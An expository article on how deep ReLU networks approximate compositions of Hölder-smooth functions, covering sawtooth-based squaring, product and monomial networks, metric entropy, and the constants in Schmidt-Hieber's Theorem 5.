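# How deep neural networks approximate compositions of Hölder functions, and what size they need

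## Compositional functions, Hölder smoothness and network size

A deep neural network is a function computed in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results on. Approximation theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how well simple functions can approximate complicated ones. For neural networks, this includes studying the size, meaning the number of layers, units and weights, needed to approximate a target function to within a given error.

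If a target function is only assumed to be smooth, the number of weights a network needs to approximate it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Much of the recent theory therefore concerns targets with more structure, in particular compositional functions, which are built by feeding simple functions of a few variables into one another.

### Networks and their size

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, build networks from a single part, the neuron or unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function σ to the total. Units that share the same inputs form a layer. The theorems here concern the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In symbols a ReLU network is

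f(x) = A_L(σ(A_(L−1)( … σ(A_0(x)) … ))),

where each A_i is an affine map z ↦ W_i z + v_i, with a weight matrix W_i and a bias vector v_i, and σ acts on each coordinate separately. Since σ consists of two straight pieces, every function of this form is continuous and piecewise linear.

The depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. The width N is the largest number of units in any hidden layer. Definitions of depth vary. Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory*, count affine maps, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, includes the input and output layers, which gives the same network depth 3. The convention does not affect the rates, but it matters when comparing theorems.

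A finer measure of size is S, the number of nonzero weights and biases. In a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, S is of order N²L, because each affine map between layers of N units has N² weights and N biases. A sparse network can be just as wide with far fewer nonzero entries. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, uses sparse networks, and S acts as the effective dimension of the model there, rather than the total number of available weights.

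For example, |x − 1/2| equals σ(x − 1/2) + σ(1/2 − x), a network with one hidden layer of two units. It has six nonzero parameters: input weights 1 and −1, biases −1/2 and 1/2, and two output weights equal to 1.

The weight magnitude is the largest absolute value among the weights and biases. A network with huge weights can rise almost vertically, so it can imitate a step function with very few units. Schmidt-Hieber limits the weight magnitude to 1 because, in practice, trained weights usually stay close to their starting values, and common starting schemes use nearly orthogonal matrices. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1 in absolute value.

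Accuracy, written ε, is the uniform error, the largest value of |f(x) − φ(x)| over the domain, usually the cube [0,1]^d, where f is the target and φ is the network. This is a strict standard, since too large an error at a single point is enough to fail it. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, concede that the mean squared error is more relevant for machine learning, but they keep the uniform error because it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, which is unknown in practice.

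### Hölder smoothness

A number β > 0 measures how smooth a target is. Let m be the largest integer strictly below β. A function f has Hölder smoothness β if its partial derivatives up to order m exist and are bounded, and if every derivative of order m, written ∂^α f, satisfies

|∂^α f(x) − ∂^α f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^(β − m)

for some constant C, where |x − y| is the largest difference in any coordinate. To measure the size of f, add up the maximum absolute values of f and of all these derivatives, then add the smallest constant C that works for each derivative of order m. The Hölder ball of radius K contains the functions for which this sum is at most K.

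The word "strictly" decides what happens at whole numbers. For β = 1 it gives m = 0, so the function need not have a derivative at all, and for β = 2 only first derivatives need exist. One example on the interval [0,1] for each of three values:

- β = 1/2: the square root √x. The difference between √x and √y is never more than |x − y|^(1/2), although the graph is vertical at 0. Its maximum is 1 and its Hölder constant is 1, so it lies in the ball of radius 2.
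- β = 1: the function |x − 1/2|. It has a corner at 1/2, but its values never change faster than x does (mathematicians call a function with such a limit on its slope Lipschitz). A radius of 3/2 is enough.
- β = 2: the function (x − 1/2)|x − 1/2|, two half-parabolas that meet at 1/2. Its derivative 2|x − 1/2| has a corner, and its second derivative jumps from −2 to 2. The sum is 1/4 + 1 + 2, so the radius is 13/4.

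Definitions vary slightly between papers. Schmidt-Hieber bounds the sum of these quantities, while *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) bounds the largest. This changes K by a constant factor but does not change the rates.

### What it takes to describe a smooth function

The usual way to describe an arbitrary function f in a Hölder ball on [0,1]^d to within ε everywhere is to divide the cube into cells of side h and record the value of f and its partial derivatives up to order m at one corner of each cell. These numbers determine a Taylor polynomial that differs from f by at most a constant times h^β inside the cell. Choosing h = ε^(1/β) makes the error at most a constant times ε. There are then of order ε^(-d/β) cells, and the number of coefficients in each depends on d and m but not on ε, so the whole description takes of order ε^(-d/β) numbers.

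With β = 2 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the cells have side 0.1, so there are 10^d of them, each with d + 1 coefficients. The total is 4,000 coefficients for three variables and 110 billion for ten. Extra smoothness helps greatly because the exponent depends only on the ratio d/β. With β = 4 and ten variables, there are only 100,000 cells, and although each now has 286 coefficients, the total is below 29 million. But for any fixed β, the exponent still grows in proportion to d, so the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is called the curse of dimensionality, a term that also covers the matching growth in the amount of data a learner needs.

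Counting bits is safer than counting parameters when we ask whether a cleverer method could manage with fewer, because a single real number can hold unlimited information in its digits. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an example with only three parameters. With suitable parameter values, the formula θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos(⌊θ_3 x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, comes as close as one likes to any continuous function on [0,1].

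To count bits, consider balls of radius ε in the space of functions, each ball containing everything within uniform distance ε of its centre. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of such balls that together contain the whole class. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. Elbrächter and colleagues explain the link to storage: number the balls, and record for each function the number of a ball that contains it. With logarithms to base 2, the metric entropy, rounded up, is the number of bits this requires, and no other code of fixed length can do better. (Mao and Xu attach the name to the inverse quantity, the smallest radius that 2^m balls allow, which carries the same information.)

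The metric entropy of the d-dimensional cube is of order d log(1/ε), so each additional coordinate adds the same number of bits, of order log(1/ε). Elbrächter and colleagues quote an entropy of order ε^(-d) for Lipschitz functions on that cube with a fixed Lipschitz constant. For the Hölder ball in general, the entropy is of order ε^(-d/β), the same order as the number of Taylor coefficients.

No method can use fewer bits, as the following argument shows. We again divide the cube into cells and place a smooth bump in each, pointing either up or down. A bump of width h can have a height of order h^β without leaving the Hölder ball, so if the side of each cell is a suitable multiple of ε^(1/β), the bumps can be slightly taller than ε. Two different patterns of ups and downs then differ by more than 2ε somewhere, so no ball of radius ε contains both. With M cells there are 2^M patterns, so covering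 them takes at least 2^M balls, and specifying a ball takes at least M bits, where M is of order ε^(-d/β).

The Taylor description uses slightly more bits than necessary because it stores each coefficient separately, which takes about log(1/ε) bits per coefficient. Nagler instead uses suitable differences between coefficients, which take much less space because the coefficients of a smooth function also vary smoothly from cell to cell. The entropy estimate itself is old. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) cites Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) for the lower bound and the 1996 textbook by van der Vaart and Wellner for the upper bound.

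### Compositional functions

A network cannot get round this limit for the Hölder ball as a whole. It can only do better on a smaller class of targets. The class that Schmidt-Hieber proposed consists of functions

f = g_q ∘ g_(q−1) ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

where the symbol ∘ means that the output of the function on its right becomes the input of the function on its left, so g_0 acts first. Each g_i turns a list of d_i numbers into a list of d_(i+1) numbers, starting from d_0 = d and ending with a single number. Every entry of the output list is a component function of its own. It depends on at most t_i of the d_i available inputs and belongs to a Hölder ball with smoothness β_i and radius K. The intermediate values stay in intervals whose endpoints are at most K in absolute value. A class of this kind is therefore fixed by q, the radius K and three lists: the lengths d_i, the component dimensions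 t_i and the smoothnesses β_i.

The class is useful because t_i can be smaller than d_i, so each component may use only a few entries of a long list. In Schmidt-Hieber's example with three inputs, the first stage applies one function to x_3 and another to x_2, and the second stage combines the two results, so d_0 = 3, t_0 = 1 and d_1 = t_1 = 2. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) extends the class by giving each component its own dimension and smoothness. *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression* (2026) still uses the original version and notes that the ordinary Hölder class is the special case q = 0.

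The same function usually has many decompositions. The product xy is already a smooth function of two variables, which gives q = 0. Nagler and Langer also write it as ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, where the first stage computes the two squares and the second subtracts them. One could split this further by first computing x + y and x − y, then squaring each, then subtracting. Schmidt-Hieber picks the decomposition that gives the fastest rate. The decomposition doesn't need to be unique because the aim is to recover f, not its parts.

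The value of q does not determine the depth of the network, because approximating a single g_i may take many layers. The decomposition is an assumption about the target function and does not depend on any network.

One example will serve throughout. Poggio and colleagues use a function of eight variables made of seven functions of two variables each:

y_1 = h_11(x_1, x_2), y_2 = h_12(x_3, x_4), y_3 = h_13(x_5, x_6), y_4 = h_14(x_7, x_8);

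z_1 = h_21(y_1, y_2), z_2 = h_22(y_3, y_4);

f = h_3(z_1, z_2).

The function f has eight inputs, grouped into four neighbouring pairs. Each of the functions h_11 to h_14 takes one pair and returns a single number. Then h_21 takes the first two of these numbers, h_22 takes the last two, and h_3 combines their outputs to give the value of f. Here q = 2, the lengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and every t_i equals 2. If all seven functions have smoothness β = 2, every β_i also equals 2.

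In this tree, x_1 and x_2 influence the result only through h_11(x_1, x_2). A generic smooth function of eight variables has no such restriction, so the tree functions are a small part of that class. Mao and Xu attribute many of the apparent advantages of neural networks to differences of this kind between function classes, rather than to any intrinsic superiority of the architecture. Their examples involve other classes, but the same reasoning applies here. If a small network can approximate the tree functions, it is only because these functions take fewer bits to describe than generic smooth ones.

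### Existence, data and training

A theorem about network size addresses only the question of approximation, which is whether a network with a fixed depth, width and pattern of connections can come within ε of the tree function for some choice of weights. The theorem does not require a method for finding those weights. Elbrächter and colleagues describe their subject as what is possible with no constraint on the learning algorithm or the amount of training data.

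In estimation, a learner sees f only at n points, usually with noise. It may choose the empirical risk minimiser, the network in the class with the smallest average squared error on those points. Whether that network is close to f elsewhere depends on n and on how rich the class is, since a very rich class can also fit the noise.

Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, but it can stop well short of the best network in the class. Schmidt-Hieber accounts for this shortfall without analysing the training procedure. He defines Δ_n as the expected gap between the training error a method reaches and the smallest training error in the class, and includes it in his theorem as a separate term.

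Petersen and Zech organise their textbook around the same division, with an error term for each part. The division is easy to blur, because a proof that a small network exists sounds like an explanation of why trained networks work. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) believe that compositional structure drives the success of deep learning, but they warn in *Position* that it does not guarantee efficient learning from examples. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) uses the phrase "existence is not emergence" to make this point.

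The earliest results were universal approximation theorems. In 1989 Cybenko, and independently Hornik and colleagues, proved that a network with one hidden layer can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain if it has enough units. These theorems gave no bound on the number of units needed. By the late 1990s Mhaskar and others had proved rates of about ε^(-d/β) for shallow networks with smooth activation functions. Rates for deep ReLU networks date from about 2017, when Yarotsky showed that depth of order log(1/ε) and about ε^(-d/β) log(1/ε) weights suffice for whole-number β. Liang and Srikant had obtained partly overlapping results at almost the same time. Poggio and colleagues and Schmidt-Hieber began studying compositional target functions around then too.

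## How ReLU layers multiply: the square, the product and the monomial

The Taylor polynomials of a smooth function contain products of variables, such as x_1x_2 or x_1²x_2. A ReLU network cannot compute these exactly, because its output is piecewise linear and the graph of a product is curved. But with enough layers, it can approximate them closely using few units. The usual construction starts with the square of a number, gets the product of two numbers from squares, and builds longer products from products of two.

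### The tent map and the sawtooth

The basic component is the tent map,

τ(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1),

a network with one hidden layer of three units. Between 0 and 1/2 only the first unit is active, so τ(x) = 2x. At 1/2 the second unit switches on and changes the slope from 2 to −2, which brings the graph back down to 0 at x = 1. From there on the third unit cancels the slope and τ stays at 0. For inputs in [0,1] the third unit always outputs zero, so two units are enough.

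The output of the tent map lies in [0,1], so it is a valid input for another tent map. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this property as the reason repeated composition works so naturally here. We write τ_j for j tent maps in a row. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, τ(x) goes from 0 to 1, and a second tent map applied to it rises and falls once. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, τ(x) returns to 0, and the second tent map rises and falls again. So τ_2 has two teeth and four linear pieces. Each further tent map doubles these numbers, so τ_j is a sawtooth with 2^j linear pieces, whose slopes alternate between 2^j and −2^j. It equals 0 at the even multiples of 2^(-j) and 1 at the odd ones.

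Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, used this sawtooth to separate deep networks from shallow ones by counting linear pieces. Adding two piecewise linear functions of one variable, with a and b pieces, gives at most a + b pieces, but composing them can give ab, so adding layers can increase the number of pieces much faster than adding units to a layer. His example is a set of evenly spaced points on a line with alternating labels 0 and 1. For 2^23 points, about 8.4 million, a network with 46 layers of at most two units labels every point correctly, while any network with two layers of at most 512 units gets at least a sixth of them wrong. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews his more general result of 2016, whose lower bound also covers boosted decision trees and certain convolutional networks.

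Telgarsky considered it a weakness that his result covered only a countable family of functions. People rarely need to approximate a sawtooth with millions of teeth, but Yarotsky used such sawtooths to approximate a much more ordinary function, the square.

### The square

Let S_r be the function that agrees with x² at the points 0, 2^(-r), 2·2^(-r), …, 1 and is linear in between. (S without a subscript is the parameter count.) For r = 0 the only points are 0 and 1, so S_0(x) = x.

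Going from S_(r−1) to S_r adds a new point halfway between each pair of neighbours. Let c be a new point and h = 2^(-r) its distance from the old points on either side. There the old function has the value

((c − h)² + (c + h)²)/2 = c² + h²,

which is too large by h² = 4^(-r). This excess does not depend on c. The difference S_(r−1) − S_r is therefore 0 at every old point, 4^(-r) at every new point and linear in between, which makes it exactly 4^(-r) τ_r. Subtracting one such correction after another gives

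S_r(x) = x − Σ_{j=1..r} 4^(-j) τ_j(x).

The same trick does not work directly for x³, where the excess is 3ch² and the teeth would need different heights.

On an interval from a to b, the straight line joining the endpoints of the graph of x² lies above x² by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it equals (b − a)²/4. With b − a = 2^(-r), the error of S_r is at most 2^(-2r−2), and S_r never falls below x². For example, when x = 0.3 and r = 3, the three sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, so S_3(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.00625 = 0.09375, while the true square is 0.09.

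A network can compute S_r with one hidden layer for each tent map. Each layer after the first has three units, two for the tent map and one to carry the running total S_(j−1) forward. The first layer needs only two, because the running total is still x. The network has 3r − 1 units and 8r − 3 nonzero parameters in total. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version that keeps x in a separate channel and has width at most 5. A single hidden layer can also compute S_r, with one unit for each linear piece.

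| r | Linear pieces | Largest error | Units in r hidden layers | Units in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/16 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/64 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/256 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/4,194,304 | 29 | 1,024 |

Depth brings no saving up to r = 3, but the saving grows quickly after that. Each additional layer divides the error by four, so reaching accuracy ε takes about ½ log_2(1/ε) layers, and the numbers of units and parameters are also of order log(1/ε).

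A shallow network needs many more units than a deep one, however its linear pieces are chosen. No straight line stays within less than w²/8 of x² over an interval of length w, so an approximation with error ε needs at least 1/√(8ε) pieces. Each unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend. For ε = 10^(-6), a single layer therefore needs at least 353 units, whereas the deep network uses 26 units in nine layers. Yarotsky proved more generally that a network with a fixed number L of hidden layers needs at least on the order of ε^(-1/(2L)) units to approximate a twice continuously differentiable function that is not linear. (His formula has L − 2 in place of L because he counts the input and output layers.) A second or third hidden layer reduces the number of units considerably, but that number grows as slowly as log(1/ε) only if the depth increases as ε shrinks.

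### From squares to products

The binomial formula turns squares into products:

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

Mathematicians call this polarisation. For numbers u and v in [0,1], Nagler uses a variant in which all three squared numbers also lie in [0,1]:

uv = 2((u + v)/2)² − u²/2 − v²/2.

The network replaces each square by S_r, which exceeds the true square by between 0 and δ = 2^(-2r−2). The first term therefore makes the result too large by at most 2δ, and the other two together make it too small by at most δ, so the product is accurate to 2δ. Nagler adds the three errors without regard to sign and gets the slightly looser bound 3δ. With r = 3, the network returns 0.153125 for 0.3 times 0.5.

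Inputs between −M and M need rescaling. Yarotsky applies the squaring network to |x + y|/(2M), |x|/(2M) and |y|/(2M), combines the outputs, and multiplies the result by a constant to undo the scaling. (The constant should be 2M², but his paper has M²/8.) This multiplication also magnifies the error by a factor of order M², so each doubling of M requires one more layer to keep the same accuracy.

His version also returns exactly 0 when either input is 0. If x = 0, the terms with |x + y| and |y| cancel, and the case y = 0 is similar. This matters when products switch local approximations on and off. Nagler's variant lacks this property and can return as much as 2δ when u = 0.

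The tent map has weights of 2 and 4, and Schmidt-Hieber wanted none above 1. He shrinks the teeth as he goes, using

T_k(x) = σ(x/2) − σ(x − 2^(1−2k)).

Applying T_1, then T_2, and so on up to T_k gives the already scaled function 4^(-k) τ_k(x). The sum of the first m of these functions approximates x − x². With a slightly different polarisation formula, the product needs only two such sums instead of three squares. The resulting network has m + 4 hidden layers of at most six units, all weights at most 1 and an error of at most 2^(-m). This bound is loose, because the sum of m terms equals x − S_m(x) and so has an error of at most 2^(-2m−2). About half as many layers would be enough for an error of 2^(-m).

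### Rules for combining networks

The product network contains several copies of the squaring network side by side, and later constructions combine hundreds of small networks. The table gives rules for the size of a network built from two others, which have depths L_1 and L_2, widths N_1 and N_2, and S_1 and S_2 nonzero parameters.

| Operation | Depth | Width | Nonzero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
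| Stacking, with c numbers passed on | L_1 + L_2 + 1 | largest of N_1, N_2 and 2c | at most 2(S_1 + S_2) |
| Running in parallel, at equal depth L | L | N_1 + N_2 | S_1 + S_2 |
| Padding with q layers, for d inputs in [0,1] | L_1 + q | larger of N_1 and d | S_1 + qd |

Parallel networks must have the same depth, so we pad the shorter one with initial layers that leave its inputs unchanged. If x is nonnegative, each layer needs only one ReLU unit with weight 1 to copy it, because σ(x) = x. If x may have either sign, two units are enough, because x = σ(x) − σ(−x). The copying adds no error, however many layers there are.

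The same identity explains the extra layer in the rule for stacking. Nagler puts a layer with two units per number between the two networks, which keeps every weight within the original bounds. Merging the last affine map of the first network with the first affine map of the second would save this layer, but it would multiply their weight matrices, and the entries of the product can be much larger than those of either matrix. If the numbers passed between the networks are never negative, one unit per number is enough, and the total parameter count is the sum of the two networks' counts.

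Putting two copies of a network in parallel doubles the number of nonzero weights, but a fully connected network of the same total width has about four times as many available weights as one copy, because the possible connections between the copies also count.

### From products to monomials

A monomial such as x_1²x_2 is a product with repeated factors, here x_1, x_1 and x_2. To multiply k numbers in [0,1], Schmidt-Hieber arranges the multiplications in a binary tree. The first level multiplies the numbers in pairs, and each later level multiplies the previous results in pairs until one number remains. If k is not a power of two, he fills the empty places with ones.

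The network clips each product to [0,1] before passing it to the next multiplication. Since the true product lies in [0,1], clipping never increases the error, and it keeps the next multiplication's inputs within range. Suppose each multiplication adds an error of at most η. If its two inputs have errors e_1 and e_2, the output is off by at most e_1 + e_2 + η, because neither factor exceeds 1. Multiplying k numbers takes k − 1 multiplications, so the total error is at most (k − 1)η.

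Nagler multiplies the numbers one after another, which has the same error bound. The tree is much shallower, with about log_2 k levels rather than k − 1. Schmidt-Hieber's networks with m = 13 are accurate enough to compute a product of eight numbers to within 0.001. Each level then takes 18 hidden layers, so the tree has 54 hidden layers, and a chain of the same networks would have 126.

Nagler reduces the depth by making the layers wider. A single layer of about N units can replace log_2 N successive tent maps, since it can produce N linear pieces. For any choice of N and L, his networks for monomials of degree up to k in D variables have width (D + 6)N, depth 4kL and error at most 3kN^(-L).

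With either method, the number of parameters for one monomial grows only like log(1/ε), and the number of variables does not appear in any exponent. The curse of dimensionality comes from the number of local Taylor polynomials, not from multiplication.

### Smooth activations and large weights

Networks with a smooth activation function ρ can square a number without any depth. Choose a point a where the second derivative ρ''(a) is not zero, and a small number h. Then

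(ρ(a + hx) − 2ρ(a) + ρ(a − hx)) / (h² ρ''(a))

is close to x², as a Taylor expansion around a shows: the constant and linear terms cancel, and the quadratic term is what remains. If ρ has four continuous derivatives, the error is of order h². The middle term is a constant, so one hidden layer of two units is enough for any accuracy. ReLU offers no such shortcut, because it has no curvature anywhere. Away from 0 its second difference vanishes for small h, and at 0 it gives a multiple of |x|.

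The shortcut needs large output weights, which grow like 1/h² and so like 1/ε. With ρ(x) = e^x and a = 0, an error of 10^(-6) on [0,1] requires weights of about 83,000. The network also has to subtract nearly equal numbers and magnify the difference, which is hard to do accurately with limited numerical precision. Schmidt-Hieber objects that existing theory often needs weights that tend to infinity as the sample size grows.

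Allowing large weights also makes a class of networks richer and therefore harder to learn from data. Nagler uses a bound of order N²L² log(NB) on the metric entropy of fully connected networks with weights up to B. Weights of order 1/ε add only a logarithmic factor to this bound, but weights that grow exponentially with depth add much more, and if the weights are unbounded, the entropy is infinite.

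A network can be steep even when each of its weights is bounded. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures the overall size of a network's weights by a norm, and proves that any network computing the sawtooth τ_j, whatever its depth, has a norm of at least (2^j − 1)2^j. For ten tent maps (j = 10), this is more than a million, so by this measure depth brings little or no benefit for the sawtooth. By contrast, the slope of S_r, the approximation to the square, rises by less than 2 in total across [0,1], and wide, shallow networks can compute S_r with a small norm.

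## Approximating one Hölder function with a sparse network

A network that can multiply can also evaluate polynomials, but a single low-degree polynomial is close to a smooth function only near one point. Approximating the function on a whole cube takes many polynomials, each accurate in its own region, and a way to pass between them without a jump, because every ReLU network is continuous. Yarotsky built such networks in 2017, and Schmidt-Hieber adapted them so that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. Theorem 5 of his paper states the result with explicit constants for a function f of t variables on [0,1]^t with Hölder smoothness β and radius K, such as one component of a compositional function.

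### Blending Taylor polynomials

Choose a whole number g and divide the cube into g^t cells of side 1/g. The corners of the cells form a grid of (g + 1)^t points. At each grid point a, let P_a be the Taylor polynomial of f with all terms of degree below β,

P_a(x) = Σ_{|α|<β} ∂^α f(a) (x − a)^α / α!.

Here α is a list of t exponents with sum |α|, (x − a)^α is the product of the corresponding powers, and α! is the product of the factorials. P_a differs from f by at most K g^(-β) at points within distance 1/g of a.

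To combine the polynomials, give each grid point a bump function,

b_a(x) = σ(1 − g|x_1 − a_1|) · … · σ(1 − g|x_t − a_t|).

The bump equals 1 at a and falls to 0 once any coordinate is 1/g away. At every x the bumps add up to exactly 1, and at most 2^t of them are nonzero, namely those at the corners of the cell containing x. The sum

Σ_a b_a(x) P_a(x)

is therefore a weighted average of at most 2^t numbers. Each of them is within K g^(-β) of f(x), so the average is too.

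For example, take f(x) = x² in one variable with β = 2 and g = 10, so the polynomials are tangent lines. At x = 0.37, the tangent at 0.3 gives 0.132 and the tangent at 0.4 gives 0.136. The bumps weight these values by 0.3 and 0.7, so the blend is 0.1348, while the true square is 0.1369. As x moves towards 0.4, the weight shifts smoothly from the first tangent to the second.

### Turning the blend into a network

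Expanding every P_a in powers of x instead of powers of x − a gives all the polynomials the same monomials. The network then computes each monomial once and, in one layer, forms every P_a as a weighted sum of them. The weights in this layer are the polynomials' coefficients, one for each grid point and monomial. Nagler calls this explicit storage, in contrast to constructions that pack many coefficients into a single weight. When t = β = 2, the only monomials are 1, x_1 and x_2, so this part needs no multiplication.

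Each polynomial P_a may have coefficients larger than 1, but the absolute values of its coefficients add up to at most K e^t. The network therefore computes P_a/B + 1/2, where B is 2K e^t rounded up. This number lies in [0,1], as inputs to the product network must.

The bumps also have to be scaled down, because their sides have slope g. Two hidden layers compute the lower hats σ(1/g − |x_j − a_j|), which have slope 1, for every coordinate and every grid value. For each grid point, a binary tree of product networks multiplies t of these hats to get b_a(x)/g^t. One more product network per grid point multiplies this by the scaled polynomial, and the network adds up the results.

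Schmidt-Hieber's product network, like Yarotsky's, returns exactly 0 when either input is 0. A grid point whose bump is 0 at x therefore adds exactly 0 to the sum. At most 2^t bumps are nonzero at any x, so at most 2^t products can contribute errors, however fine the grid. If the product network returned a small positive number when an input was 0, the errors from all (g + 1)^t grid points could accumulate.

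Finally, the network undoes the scaling by subtracting 1/(2g^t) and multiplying by B g^t. Because a single weight of that size is not allowed, the network copies the number into g^t units and adds up the copies, then does the same with B units, using only weights equal to 1. It treats positive and negative values separately. This step magnifies the multiplication errors by B g^t, so a finer grid requires more accurate products.

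### Theorem 5

The theorem has two adjustable whole numbers. The number m sets the precision of each product, 2^(-m). The number M sets the size of the grid: g is the largest integer for which (g + 1)^t is at most M. (Schmidt-Hieber writes N for M and r for t.) If M is at least (β + 1)^t and at least (K + 1)e^t, there is a ReLU network with all weights and biases at most 1 in absolute value and with

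- depth 8 + (m + 5)(1 + ⌈log_2 max(t, β)⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up,
- width 6(t + ⌈β⌉)M,
- at most 141(t + β + 1)^(3+t) M(m + 6) nonzero parameters,

whose uniform distance from f is at most

(2K + 1)(1 + t² + β²) 6^t M 2^(-m) + K 3^β M^(-β/t).

The first term bounds the multiplication error, including how much it grows at the end. The second term bounds the Taylor error K g^(-β), rewritten in terms of M. The two conditions on M ensure that the monomials and the copying units fit within the stated width.

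To reach accuracy ε, we choose M of order ε^(-t/β), which makes the Taylor term of order ε. For the multiplication term, M 2^(-m) must also be of order ε, so m must be about (1 + t/β) log_2(1/ε) plus a constant. The depth is therefore of order log(1/ε), the width of order ε^(-t/β), and the number of nonzero parameters S of order ε^(-t/β) log(1/ε). Apart from the logarithmic factor, which comes from the multiplications, the network is no larger than the list of Taylor coefficients that describes f.

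When the theorem is applied to a composition, the components may need different grids and precisions, but the original proof used the same m and M for all of them. In *Correction to "Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function"*, Schmidt-Hieber and Vu (2023) choose m and M separately for each component so that M 2^(-m) is at most M^(-β/t). The correction does not change Theorem 5.

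The logarithm is not always necessary. *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks* (2017) constructs sparse networks with on the order of ε^(-t/β) nonzero weights and a depth that does not grow as ε shrinks. For t = β = 2, they need at most 35 layers at any accuracy. But the paper measures error as an average over the cube, so the error can still be large in small regions. For Lipschitz functions, *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) avoids the logarithm even for the uniform error. Its networks have on the order of N nonzero parameters, a depth of order log N and an error of order N^(-1/t).

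The exponent can also improve if the inputs fill only part of the cube. *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) considers inputs on a smooth surface of dimension d* inside a space of much higher dimension. The networks compute local coordinates on the surface and then approximate the function in those coordinates. They need on the order of ε^(-d*/β) log(1/ε) nonzero parameters.

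### The size of the constants

Take t = 2, β = 2, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, which could describe one of the two-variable functions in the eight-variable tree. The error bound becomes

972 M 2^(-m) + 9/M.

With M = 1,800, the Taylor term is 0.005. The smallest m that brings the multiplication term below 0.005 is 29, and the total is then about 0.0083. The network has depth 76 and width 43,200, and the theorem guarantees at most

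141 · 5^5 · 1,800 · 35 ≈ 2.8 × 10^10

nonzero parameters. That is 28 billion parameters for a smooth function of two variables, to an accuracy of one per cent.

The network in the proof is much smaller. Schmidt-Hieber counts the parameters of each part, then replaces these counts with larger but simpler expressions to get one formula for all t and β. For this example, his intermediate counts add up to about 15 million parameters. The grid is also finer than necessary. With M = 1,800, g is 41, and the Taylor error is at most 1/41², or about 0.0006, rather than 0.005. With g = 15 and m = 25, his intermediate estimates still give a total error below 0.01.

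| Way of counting | Grid points | Nonzero parameters | Taylor coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the theorem | 1,764 | 28 billion | 5,292 |
| Intermediate counts, same grid | 1,764 | 15 million | 5,292 |
| Intermediate counts, g = 15 | 256 | 2 million | 768 |

The same construction therefore works with about 14,000 times fewer parameters than the theorem states. Even the figure of two million is only an upper bound, partly because it counts every small product network as fully connected. Schmidt-Hieber (2020) confirms in his *Rejoinder* to comments on the paper that he did not try to minimise the constants.

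The gap widens with the number of variables. The next table keeps β = 2, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, with M chosen so that the Taylor term accounts for half of the permitted error.

| t | M | 141(t + β + 1)^(3+t) | Depth | Bound on nonzero parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 36,096 | 58 | 4.0 × 10^7 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 440,625 | 76 | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 161 | 2.0 × 10^16 |
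| 8 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 4.0 × 10^13 | 348 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the number of bits needed to describe an arbitrary Hölder function grows exponentially with t. Even the coarser grid with g = 15 has 16^t points, or 4.3 billion for t = 8. The factor in the third column, however, grows faster than exponentially with t, and much of it comes from simplifications in the proof.

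Given these figures, the theorem can't be used to size a real network, but it does show how the size has to change with ε for a given kind of function. Going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.001 with t = β = 2 multiplies M by 10 and raises m from 29 to 36, so the parameter bound grows by a factor of about 12. Later work often uses only this scaling. For instance, *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (2026) takes Theorem 5 as given and absorbs all its constants into order-of-magnitude notation.

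The constants can still matter within the theory. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in their *Discussion of* the paper, look at additive functions f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d). Such a function is a composition that applies the one-variable functions and then adds the d results. A single output layer can do the addition exactly with d weights. Schmidt-Hieber's general argument instead treats the addition as a Hölder function with t = d and a very high smoothness, max(β, 2)·d. Using this smoothness in place of β keeps the exponent t/β small, but it makes the condition that M be at least (β + 1)^t very demanding. For ten functions of smoothness 2, M has to be at least 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13, to add ten numbers. Ghorbani and colleagues calculate that this pushes the required sample size in the regression problem to order d^d.

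They suggest having the network add the numbers in pairs over log_2 d rounds. Schmidt-Hieber replies with a more direct solution, which is to build d separate one-variable networks and add their outputs in the last layer. Both the number of parameters and the error bound then grow only linearly with d. The d^d therefore came from the proof and is unnecessary for a network designed for additive functions.

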